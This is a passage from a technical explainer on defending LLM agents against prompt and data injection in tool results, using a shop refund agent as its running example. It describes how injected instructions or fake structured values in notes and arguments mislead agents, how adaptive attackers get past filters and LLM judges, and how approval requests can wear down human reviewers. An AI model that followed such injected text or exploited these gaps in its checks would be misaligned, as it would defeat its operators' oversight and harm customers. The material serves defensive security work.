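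The structured data sits in a field named `structuredContent`. In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) required this field to contain a JSON object. The 2026 revision allows any JSON value, such as a list or a single number. According to a Model Context Protocol page on the change, older clients may reject the new forms, so a server that uses them must also send the data as text. For other structured results, the specification recommends a text copy.

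A result can therefore arrive as both text and structured data, and the output schema covers only the structured copy. If the client validates that copy but gives the model the text, the model reads unchecked data. A guard that checks one call while the executor runs another has the same fault. Comparing the copies isn't always simple. In one of the specification's examples, the text is an English sentence about the users found, while the structured copy is a list. The client can more safely discard the text and serialize the validated object for the model.

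Error messages can also bypass the output schema, because a tool can report a failed call to the model in free text. For example, a shop that distrusts a courier's tool could replace its error messages with a fixed set of error codes, but the shop's agent would then have less help in fixing mistakes.

For `order_status`, a good output schema would limit `status` to a few values, fix the format of the date and cap the length of the note. The result above would pass, and it would still pass if `note` contained an instruction to the agent. The protocol also requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but its list of security duties doesn't define what that involves.

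### Exact and approximate reading

A JSON parser separates values by exact rules. In call F, it keeps the inner amount of 200 as part of the `reason` string and returns a single `amount` of 20.

A language model reads the same characters as tokens. It has learned from examples that quotation marks and brackets usually separate values, but nothing guarantees that it will apply this correctly every time, so it may treat the 200 as another amount. The model can therefore misunderstand which part of a result came from whom, even when the result is well-formed and schema-valid and every parser reads it the same way.

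Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, distinguish this problem from ordinary prompt injection. Let *I* be the instructions to the model, *T* the values that the tool's own software sets, *U* the text that outsiders write, and *a* the attacker's addition to that text. If *M* is the model's output, a successful attack has one of these effects:

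```text
Instruction injection:   M(I, T, U + a)  ≈  M(I + a, T, U)
Data injection:          M(I, T, U + a)  ≈  M(I, T + a, U)
```

In data injection, unlike the more familiar instruction injection, the model keeps working on the user's task but treats the attacker's text as data from the tool. Choi and colleagues put text that resembled the surrounding structure into untrusted fields, and six models returned the false data in 31.3–43.3% of trials on JSON and 33.3–100% on lists of web page elements.

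Training against prompt injection doesn't seem to help much against data injection. In an agent based on GPT-5.2, instruction injection succeeded 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo tasks, and data injection 49.1%. The models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better. The attacker also has to know the format of the data, which anyone can look up for an open-source tool.

Structure still gives some protection against ordinary injection. *ToolHazard* (2026) compared tool results in free-form text and in two structured formats, JSON and YAML, under otherwise identical conditions. Attacks succeeded substantially more often through free-form text. The paper's hypothesis is that explicit syntax partly separates the data from the model's instructions.

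Choi and colleagues tried two changes to the format. One adds a random code to every field name and tells the model to trust only names with that code. This reduced data injection on JSON to 0–3%. But in the full agent, 28.7% of attacks still worked, mostly by adding a false item to a list that the agent then processed as a whole. The agent completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence.

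The other change strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text. It also reduced the attacks on JSON to 0–3%, but the models' accuracy on harmless data fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%. Many of the affected fields held web addresses and file paths, which break without their punctuation.

A simpler option is for the shop to have a program parse the courier's result before any model reads it, and pass only `status` and `delivered_on` to the model that makes the decision. That model can't mistake text in the note for either field because it never receives the note. The shop still has to decide what to do with the note.

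### Restricting results to safe types

The strictest defense is to keep all untrusted material away from the model that can act. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a design in which a quarantined model reads the material but can't take consequential actions. It returns a sealed value, which ordinary software inserts into a later call without showing it to the acting model. This blocks injected instructions, but the acting model can't base any decision on what the material contains, so the design doesn't suit an agent whose next step depends on, for example, whether the box was dented.

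*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the rule. The quarantined model may pass on integers, other numbers, true/false values and choices from a list that the developer approved in advance, and it can combine several of these in one object. It may not pass on free text, which could contain instructions. The researchers also limit the length of lists, since a long enough series of numbers could encode a message. They enforce the types with the providers' structured-output features, so constrained decoding also limits what one model can write to another.

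They built three agents to test the idea:

- A shopping agent had to judge products by their reviews. The quarantined model turned each review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supported the product and how relevant it was. The acting model received the medians and the number of reviews.
- A calendar agent negotiated meetings by e-mail. The acting model received only the time slots that the other person had proposed, chosen from a fixed list. The description of the meeting stayed sealed, and software copied it into the calendar.
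- A bug-fixing agent worked from public bug reports. The quarantined model passed on the type of bug from a fixed list, the numbers of suspicious files and the relevant line numbers. Other models then proposed and ranked plans for the repair.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted types | Attacks that worked, undefended | Attacks that worked, restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
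| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

If the software enforces the types, the zero attack success rates follow from the design and don't depend on how the injected text is worded, so they are more convincing than a zero from a filter. But the attacks were simple fixed texts, so the high rates for the undefended agents are little evidence of how better-protected products would perform.

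How much the agent's performance drops depends on how much of the information fits into types. A meeting time fits completely, but a bug report doesn't because its author often explains in words what should have happened, and the agent lost about a third of its successful repairs. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a good set of fields for that task. For the shop, somebody would have to read a few hundred delivery notes and work out which facts in them affect refunds.

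### Extracting only the needed fields

A developer can let a model choose these fields for each call instead of designing them. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) observe in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that tools return more than an agent needs. An agent that wants an e-mail address may receive a whole contact record, and an attacker can hide text in any part of it.

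When the agent decides to call a tool, their system prompts a model to specify the expected data, its format, and its logical limits. Once the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fits this description, and the agent never receives the rest. For instance, if Ana asks whether she can still return her lamp, the model would specify a status and a date, and the agent would not receive the note.

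Extraction alone can't remove the risk when a task needs a long text, such as an e-mail that the user wants summarised. For these tasks, a second module gives the text to a model and checks whether the text triggers a tool call. If it does, the module prompts the model to delete the parts responsible.

Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with three open models. The table gives the results for the attack that worked best against undefended agents:

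| Model | Attacks that worked, undefended | Attacks that worked, both modules | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | With extraction only | With both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0% | 49.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 63.9% | 45.4% |

The protection is good, but Qwen3 failed nearly half the tasks it could otherwise complete. The deletion module was especially harmful because the model often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and removed something the task needed.

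Extraction alone may be the better choice. It let through roughly 1–2% of attacks across three attack types, compared with 11–14% for the undefended agents. The published averages are a quarter lower because they include attack-free runs. Giving the extracting model the whole conversation raised Qwen3's task completion from 63.9% to 72.2% but lowered Llama's from 38.1% to 25.8%. A stronger model would probably lose fewer tasks, though these results can't confirm that.

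This design is also less secure than one that uses restricted types. The extracting model reads the attacker's text and may return strings, so a hidden instruction can pass through if the model mistakes it for the data it was meant to extract.

### Screening and rewriting

Screening keeps the result and removes only the suspicious parts. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put a model called the Sanitizer between the tool and the agent. It receives the user's task, the call's arguments and the result, and rewrites the result without anything that looks like an injected instruction. A companion, the Minimizer, removes unnecessary personal data from a call's arguments, such as the data in call B.

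On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, they measured:

| Defence | Attacks that worked | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Both | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The Sanitizer reduces task completion far less than removing text altogether does. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, it cut the attack success rate from 56.1% to zero, and the agent completed more tasks with it than without it.

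Bhagwatkar and colleagues question these zeros, and much of their paper criticises the tests. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote information that the task required, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed even if it ignored the attacker's instruction. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and then counted any use of them as a successful attack. Letting the agent choose its own tools reduced the attack success rate from 73.6% to 9.3% without any defence.

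They then attacked their own filter in three stages, each applied only where the previous one had failed. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the benchmark's existing attack never worked. Texts that presented the injection as harmless, trusted-looking metadata succeeded in 12.5% of cases. An attacking model that knew about the defence and revised its text over ten rounds of feedback added another 17.5 percentage points. The Sanitizer's total miss rate was therefore 30%, compared with 75.5% for PromptArmor, a rival filter that detects and removes suspicious passages.

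The 30% figure is more useful for a team that expects determined attackers. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks broke each of eight defences more than half the time.

Screening does worse when the attacker's text contains no instruction. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Meta's PromptGuard 2 classifier detected 326 of 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck, Meta's goal check, allowed 94 of those 108 and sent the other 14 to a human reviewer. It identified the injected data as the reason in only one case, so its explanations would mostly have misled the reviewer. Choi and colleagues didn't test the Sanitizer, which might do better because it rewrites the whole result.

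A model that rewrites a result can also change a date or drop a digit. The shop can limit this risk by copying the typed fields with a program and sending only the note through the rewriting model. It can then validate the combined object against the output schema.

### What happens to the courier's note

If the shop passes the whole result to its agent, the agent can answer nearly anything Ana asks about the delivery. But the agent's only protection against harmful text in the note is the model's own training and whatever guard checks calls to the refund tool.

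With the note removed, no text from a driver or a customer reaches the model through this tool, as long as a program also checks the remaining fields. The order number must match the one requested, the status must be on the list, and the date must be a real date. The agent can still tell Ana whether her parcel has arrived and whether she is in time to return it, but not that a neighbour has it. It also can't use the dented box to support her complaint about the cracked shade, so it may refuse a refund that a person with the full record would have approved.

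A summary is a compromise between these. A free-text summary by another model keeps most of the detail, but it can repeat or paraphrase an injected instruction. A typed summary can't do that:

```json
{"left_with": "neighbour", "house_number": 12, "damage_reported": true}
```

| What the agent's model receives | Protection against instructions in the note | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
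| The whole result | only the model's own training | nothing |
| The result without the note | complete | say where the parcel is, or take account of damage |
| The result with a typed summary | complete, if software enforces the types | use any detail that the developer didn't foresee |
| The result with a rewritten note | good against known attacks, weaker against adaptive ones | use details that the rewrite lost |

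The typed summary works well for this note because its fields match the note's contents. If the next driver writes that the box smelled of smoke or that the recipient asked for a call before six, the summary has no field for that. For some jobs, such as translating delivery notes or drafting a reply to a customer's letter, no typed summary is useful because the agent has to read the original text.

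Sealed text makes one of the lost tasks possible again. The shop's software can display the courier's note below the agent's answer, so Ana learns where her lamp is without the agent's model reading the note. Sealed text doesn't help with the refund decision, and it means Ana reads text that nobody has checked.

### A false value of the right type

Suppose a customer whose lamp arrived intact adds "Box was dented" to the note. The quarantined model reads the note and returns `"damage_reported": true`, which is a permitted value. An extracting model that expects a yes or no about damage also returns yes, and a rewriting model leaves the sentence unchanged because it is an ordinary remark about a box. Every component works as intended, but the agent approves a refund based on false evidence.

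The same can happen without the note. A driver might mark a lost parcel as delivered to finish the round on time. `delivered` is a permitted value and passes all three defences. A wrong date in the right format also passes them.

The researchers acknowledge this limit. Jacob and colleagues exclude misinformation from the attacks they defend against, although the median in their shopping agent limits the influence of a single dishonest review. A delivery has only one note, so a median can't protect the shop. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, and a tool result gives an attacker's e-mail address as the doctor's. The address has the right format and the agent uses the tool the user wanted, so neither module flags the payment.

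In January 2026 they knew of no comprehensive benchmark for such cases. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) has since tested attacks that tamper with the user's task, with 1,433 attacked runs for each combination of model and defence. Choi and colleagues added data injections to AgentDojo that also corrupt values while the task stays the same. They tested CaMeL, a design in which a quarantined model extracts values for an acting model. Without further policy, 25% of the attacks succeeded, because the quarantined model extracted the wrong values. A type check would have caught only values of the wrong type.

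Stopping a false value requires knowing where it came from. CaMeL's strictest mode labels data by its origin and restricts what the agent may do with untrusted values. This mode stopped all 108 data injections, but the agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) applies a narrower check to the destination of a payment or a shared file. Ordinary software reads identities, such as account numbers, from typed tool results before turning those results into text for the model. When the agent proposes a payment, the software looks up the destination among these identities and in the user's request. Separate rules exclude attacker-written values from the lookup. A judge model can overturn a refusal, but the system never consults it about a destination that the accompanying sanitiser has removed.

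With AgentDojo's standard attack text, no attack succeeded on any combination of model and task group, and the defence added less than half a second per task. The attack was again fixed. The approach still suits refunds, because the shop already knows which account paid for the lamp and can refuse to send the money anywhere else.

The damage report is harder to check because no database records whether the shade was cracked. The courier's own software could set a field that records whether the driver or the recipient reported the damage. The shop could then give the driver's report more weight. If only the recipient reported it, the shop can ask for a photograph or limit how much it refunds without one.

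## Whether the defences add up

None of the defences so far stops all six test calls. Security guides usually recommend using several at once. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls for independent controls at different layers, "each covering the failure modes of the others". The reasoning is that each defence misses different harmful calls, so very few should get past all of them.

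*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if the layers fail independently, the stack's miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%. This calculation assumes that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the next more likely, and that attackers send calls much like those in the test. It also leaves out the harmless calls that each extra layer blocks.

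### Misses that coincide

For two layers with miss rates *m1* and *m2*, the joint miss rate is

```text
m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))
```

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both layers always miss the same calls. If each layer misses 10%, the pair misses 1% at *r* = 0, 5.5% at *r* = 0.5 and 10% at *r* = 1. A second layer with *r* = 0.5 is still worth having, since it nearly halves the misses, but the pair lets through more than five times what the multiplication predicts.

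In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured whether defences add up when they guard agent actions. The test compared the rules of the AgentTrust guard with four LLM judges from OpenAI and Anthropic on 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
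| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The combined miss rate of the rules and the judge was close to the product of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, the combined miss rate was nearly five times the product, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.43.

Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers. Two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. These figures count a call as missed if a layer refers it to a person. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek, tested on two of the three sets of actions, was equivalent to 1.26 layers, so a developer shouldn't expect much extra protection from a second validator just because another company trained it.

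Language models share errors outside security too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. That 60% can't be used as *r*, because two guards that both wrongly label a call safe always agree. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better judges may therefore each miss fewer calls, but combining them may help less.

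*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine LLM judges. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

```text
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)
```

With *k* = 9, the result is 2.18, and adding more judges at that correlation would never raise it above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

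The cause of the shared misses is less clear. Some harmful calls may be hard for any judge to recognise. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess to such difficulty, depending on the method, and concludes that the data can't settle the share. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran into the same problem in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* with seven safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce something it would normally refuse). Two separate runs of one attack on a model with no safeguards succeeded on similar requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that.

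The good result for rules plus a judge warrants some caution. Two of the three sets of actions had already helped shape the rules. On the third, which covers cloud services and similar infrastructure, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions. Even if its misses are independent of the judge's, a layer that misses half of all harmful actions still lets through about half of those the judge misses. On a set of shell commands from another research team, every layer missed most cases, and the rules' misses overlapped more with the judges'.

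Improving one layer may also leave the whole stack no better. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but any three of the judges together already caught every action the new rules caught. A company that chooses guards by their separate scores could easily pay for such an improvement. Running the whole stack on the same calls and counting what still gets through is more informative.

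### An attacker who chooses the input

All these rates are averages over fixed test sets. A joint miss rate of 1% means that one harmful test call in a hundred gets past every layer, and an attacker needs only one such call. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse the call that worked, and the 1% rate doesn't predict how often that call will succeed.

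Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three things that a tester might measure:

- whether an attacker can get the same harmful request past each defence, with a new prompt for each one
- whether two defences fail on the same prompt
- how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack

The joint miss formula uses the second of these, while the developer needs the third, and neither can be calculated from the other. Text written to get past one filter may trigger the next, which makes the stack stronger than expected, but a layer that alters the text can make a later layer less effective. In the tests, estimates from the separate safeguards were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The best safeguard, a guard model, cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time. The main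 target was an old and weakly protected model, so these rates won't carry over to a current agent, but testing only the first attack would presumably make the guard model look equally good there.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, cite work in which adaptive attackers got past 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Most of those defences had originally reported rates near zero. Their own simulation compares detectors with a rule that permits only the actions the user's task requires:

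| Defence | Attacks that worked, one attempt | Adaptive attacker, up to 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text, plus an LLM detector | 7% | 100% |
| Rule tied to the user's task | 4% | 8% |
| Both | under 1% | 8% |

The 100% figure partly reflects an assumption that detectors weaken with every attempt, and the researchers report that results from one of their two real models contradicted it. The rule's result depends less on the model, because a call that breaks an exact rule fails on every attempt. In a test with a real 7-billion-parameter model and fixed attack texts, the agent proposed the attacker's call in 84% of episodes, and the rule let 7.7% through.

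The last row of the table means that a detector behind the shop's rule, if the rule is good, reduces casual attacks but may add nothing against a persistent attacker.

### False alarms, delay and tired approvers

A harmful call has to get past every layer, but a single layer is enough to block a harmless one. If two layers have false positive rates *f1* and *f2* and their errors are independent, the combined rate is

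```text
1 − (1 − f1)·(1 − f2)
```

If two layers independently block 1% and 2% of harmless calls, together they block 2.98%. The total would be 2% if every false alarm from the first layer coincided with one from the second, and 3% if none did, so overlap lowers it only slightly. In a million calls with 100 attacks, the shop would get about 29,800 false alarms. Five independent layers at 2% each would block 9.6% of harmless calls.

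The formula can also underestimate false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated from the separate refusal rates of their seven safeguards that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts in an over-refusal test, but it refused 83%. The shop's refund calls are much less provocative than those prompts, but the gap is a good reason to measure false alarms on the whole stack too.

The total delay is the sum of the checks' times if they run in sequence, or the slowest check's time if they run in parallel. Pattern and schema checks take milliseconds, so nearly all of the delay comes from the LLM validator. Running a second validator in parallel adds little delay but doubles the cost, and by Yang's figures it adds only 0.2 to 0.4 of a layer of protection.

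People who review alarms also get used to approving requests, as Anthropic's paid testers did. An attacker can exploit this by triggering repeated requests. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who at first caught 90% of harmful requests, with no rule screening them first. A fully compromised agent that kept asking got a severe action approved in every episode. Even a reviewer who never tired approved one in 92.6% of episodes, because the agent made many requests and each had a 10% chance of approval.

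Reviews worked better when an exact rule ran first. When the simulated system asked for approval only of severe actions, the reviewer made no difference, because the rule had already blocked every harmful one. When it also asked about milder actions after the agent had read untrusted text, the compromised agent's success rate fell from 23.1% to 8.7%. Aljumaily and colleagues also propose an approval budget, which automatically denies further requests after a set number in one session. A budget is easy to add and should rarely block legitimate requests, since few customers need five refunds in one conversation. All of the figures come from assumptions about reviewers, not from tests on people.

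### The order of the checks

If every layer can only reject a call, their order doesn't change the final decision, because a call has to pass all of them. The order does affect what each layer reads and how much work it does.

Parsing has to come first because the later checks all depend on its result and repeated keys are easiest to reject at that stage. The schema check comes next. It takes little compute and removes undeclared fields and overlong strings before they reach the LLM validator, which leaves an attacker less room to address it. The schema also helps signature rules target individual fields. After parsing, a rule for shell fragments can apply to `reason` alone, where the shop expects free text.

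Ownership checks need only a database query, so they belong before the LLM validator as well. The validator then receives only calls that have the right form and concern the right customer. A human reviewer, if there is one, should see only the calls that remain after validation.

The order of the layers doesn't affect the decision unless a layer can rewrite the call or overrule an earlier refusal. A rewritten call has to go through all the checks again, as a repaired query does in HeimdaLLM. A shop might let its LLM validator clear false alarms from the signatures, which saves some work but gives up part of their protection. It should never let the validator clear a failed ownership check, since a persuasive `reason` could then get a customer a refund on somebody else's order.

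### The six calls against every defence

In the table below, "stops" and "misses" mean that the result is the same every time under the stated condition, while "may stop" means that the verdict can vary. The last column covers a rule that compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer.

| Call | Closed schema | Signatures | LLM-based validator | Shared parse | Ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
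| A: amount of the wrong type | stops, unless the software converts text to numbers | misses | may stop, if it knows the schema | misses | misses |
| B: undeclared e-mail field | stops | stops, with a rule for e-mail addresses | may stop, if it knows an outside company runs the tool | stops the leak by dropping the field | misses |
| C: `order_id` twice | misses, though strict mode keeps the model from writing it | stops, with a check for repeated keys during parsing | may stop, if it sees both copies | stops | may stop, depending on which copy it reads |
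| D: code fragment in `reason` | misses, unless it lists the permitted reasons | stops, with a rule for that fragment | may stop | misses | misses |
| E: another customer's order | misses, unless it lists Ana's orders | misses | may stop, if it has trusted facts about the owner | misses | stops |
| F: JSON text in `reason` | misses, unless it lists the permitted reasons | stops, with a ban on curly brackets | may stop, if it sees Ana's message | misses, unless the shop stops later programs from parsing `reason` | misses |

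Signatures seem to do best, catching four of the six calls, but only because the shop knows these calls in advance. The LLM validator might catch any of the six, but never with certainty, and it is also the layer most likely to block the control.

The table shows that the defences deal with different faults, which is a better reason to combine them than multiplying their miss rates. Calls A, B, C and E each have an exact check that works however the attacker words the rest of the call. For calls D and F, the surer fix is in the programs that later use `reason`. A second LLM validator would improve the odds in one column, but the shop would still have no certain answer to call E.

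### Rules about who may do what

In call E, the shop's agent is what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program with broad powers that uses them for someone who lacks them. The agent can refund any order, but Ana can't. According to Surapani and colleagues, prompt injection creates the same problem, because an outsider's text is acted on with the user's authority. One remedy is to run the refund tool with Ana's rights instead of the agent's, so that the database rejects the refund on Ben's order whatever the call contains.

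Ownership is only part of the question. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a policy engine that checks each proposed action against trusted records. Whether the policy permits a refund can depend on the state of the order, earlier actions, what the user has already seen, and whether the agent has tried the same thing before. For the shop, the rule might be:

```text
allow refund_order only if
    the order belongs to the logged-in customer
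    amount + earlier refunds on this order ≤ price paid
    the customer has confirmed this order and this amount
```

The last condition makes it easier to check whether Ana wanted her money back or a new lamp. An LLM validator has to infer this from the conversation, whereas clicking a button marked "Refund $20 for the lamp in order ord-1001" creates a record that the rule can use. One click is reasonable for a refund, but confirming each call would be tiresome if an agent made hundreds of them.

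The rules also have to be written carefully. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 33 variants of harmful calls through four versions of a rule-based guard. A list of permitted tools let 27 through, simple checks on the arguments let 18 through, more careful checks let 6 through, and permissions tied to the user's task let 1 through. The first three versions would look similar in a product description. Attackers who never varied their arguments succeeded equally often against the simple and the more careful checks.

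An agent's own model can write the wrong rules for a task. *CapLite* (2026) tested 15 small models with Progent, a system in which the model writes a list of permissions from the user's request. Some permissions were too strict and others too loose. With Progent and no attack, the agents completed 43.8% of their tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence. In the Qwen3 family, the share of successful attacks rose from 3.0% to 14.2% as the models got larger. CaMeL, which uses policies written by its developers, allowed 20 successful attacks in 13,935 episodes. *CapLite* presents a competing defence, so its results call for some caution, but it argues convincingly that software can enforce a permission perfectly and still let an attack through if the permission itself is wrong.

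### Tracing a value to its source

Some arguments, such as the delivery address for a replacement lamp, have no owner to look up. A guard can still check where the value came from and whether that source should influence it.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, built a defence around this question. It targets attacks in which the agent calls the tool that the user wanted but takes an argument, such as the payee of a bank transfer, from text an attacker wrote. Their system, AuthorityFlow, works in three stages:

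1. It splits tool results into parts with a single origin, such as a database field or the text of a review. From the user's request and the tool descriptions, it then decides which parts may settle which facts. It fixes these decisions before it looks at the proposed call.
2. For each important argument, it lists the facts behind the value and finds the text that supports each fact.
3. It accepts the argument only if the text really supports every fact and comes from a part that may settle it.

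If *S* is 1 when the evidence *E* supports fact *f*, and *A* is 1 when every source of that evidence may settle *f*, the test is

```text
accept f only if S(E, f) = 1 and A(E, f) = 1
```

The permission covers a particular source for a particular fact. The shop may use a courier's note to determine where the driver left a parcel, but not which account receives a refund. If Ana asks for a replacement at "the address in my last message", the shop may take the address from her message, but not the price of the lamp.

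Wang and colleagues tested this on 144 tasks based on AgentDojo, each with and without an attack:

| Agent's model and defence | Attacks that worked | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no defence | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, CaMeL with policies | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o, no defence | 57.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o, AuthorityFlow | 5.6% | 73.6% |

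The fall from 93% to 9% is large, and with 144 cases the true rate for these attacks is probably between 5% and 15%. Defences that look for injected instructions did much worse. MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request and compares the tool calls, let through 79.2% of the attacks on Qwen because such attacks add no new action for it to detect.

When AuthorityFlow ran without its check on sources, 62.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 28.5% when it ran without its check that the evidence supports the fact. A version that trusted or distrusted each source in the same way for every task stopped slightly more attacks than the full system, but the share of tasks it completed when there was no attack fell to 59.7%.

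AuthorityFlow is still not an exact rule, because a language model decides which sources count and whether the evidence supports a fact. With Llama 3.3 70B in that role, attacks succeeded 24.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues report no test with an attacker who adapts to the defence, and list robustness against such attacks as future work. Under attack, the blocked agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks, or 58.3% when a further step replaced the suspect value and checked it again.

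Tracing doesn't help if a permitted source contains a wrong value. *ConfGuard* (2026), which concerns agents that schedule machine maintenance, argues that a check on origin can't detect a physically implausible forecast. The shop has the same problem if its own database lists the lamp at $2,000 by mistake, though a cap on `amount` would catch that error.

### Where no exact rule exists

The limits of exact rules are the best argument for keeping an LLM validator. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes exact checks as low-overhead and predictable, but notes that many attacks use permitted routes, valid formats and available tools. Only the purpose of these attacks is wrong, and recognising it takes some judgement about meaning. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the attacks that got past the strictest rule were permitted reports with false contents or permitted e-mails with phishing links,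 which more checks on the arguments wouldn't have caught.

*Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a file and e-mail the summary to Alice. A rule can require that the agent reads only that file and sends one e-mail to Alice's address, but no rule can verify that the e-mail faithfully summarises the file. Sapien therefore lets a policy put a yes/no question to a language model, which receives only the file and the proposed e-mail. The answer can block an e-mail that the rule would allow, but it can't allow one that the rule forbids. If hidden text in the file leads the model to give the wrong answer, Alice gets a bad summary, but the attacker still can't send the file to anyone else.

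The shop could use the same arrangement for `reason`. Once the call has passed the schema and the ownership rule, a validator could compare `reason` with Ana's message and check whether both describe the same complaint. It would not need the courier's note or the agent's reasoning. If someone manipulates it into giving the wrong answer, the shop loses at most the price of one lamp, on an order that belongs to Ana.
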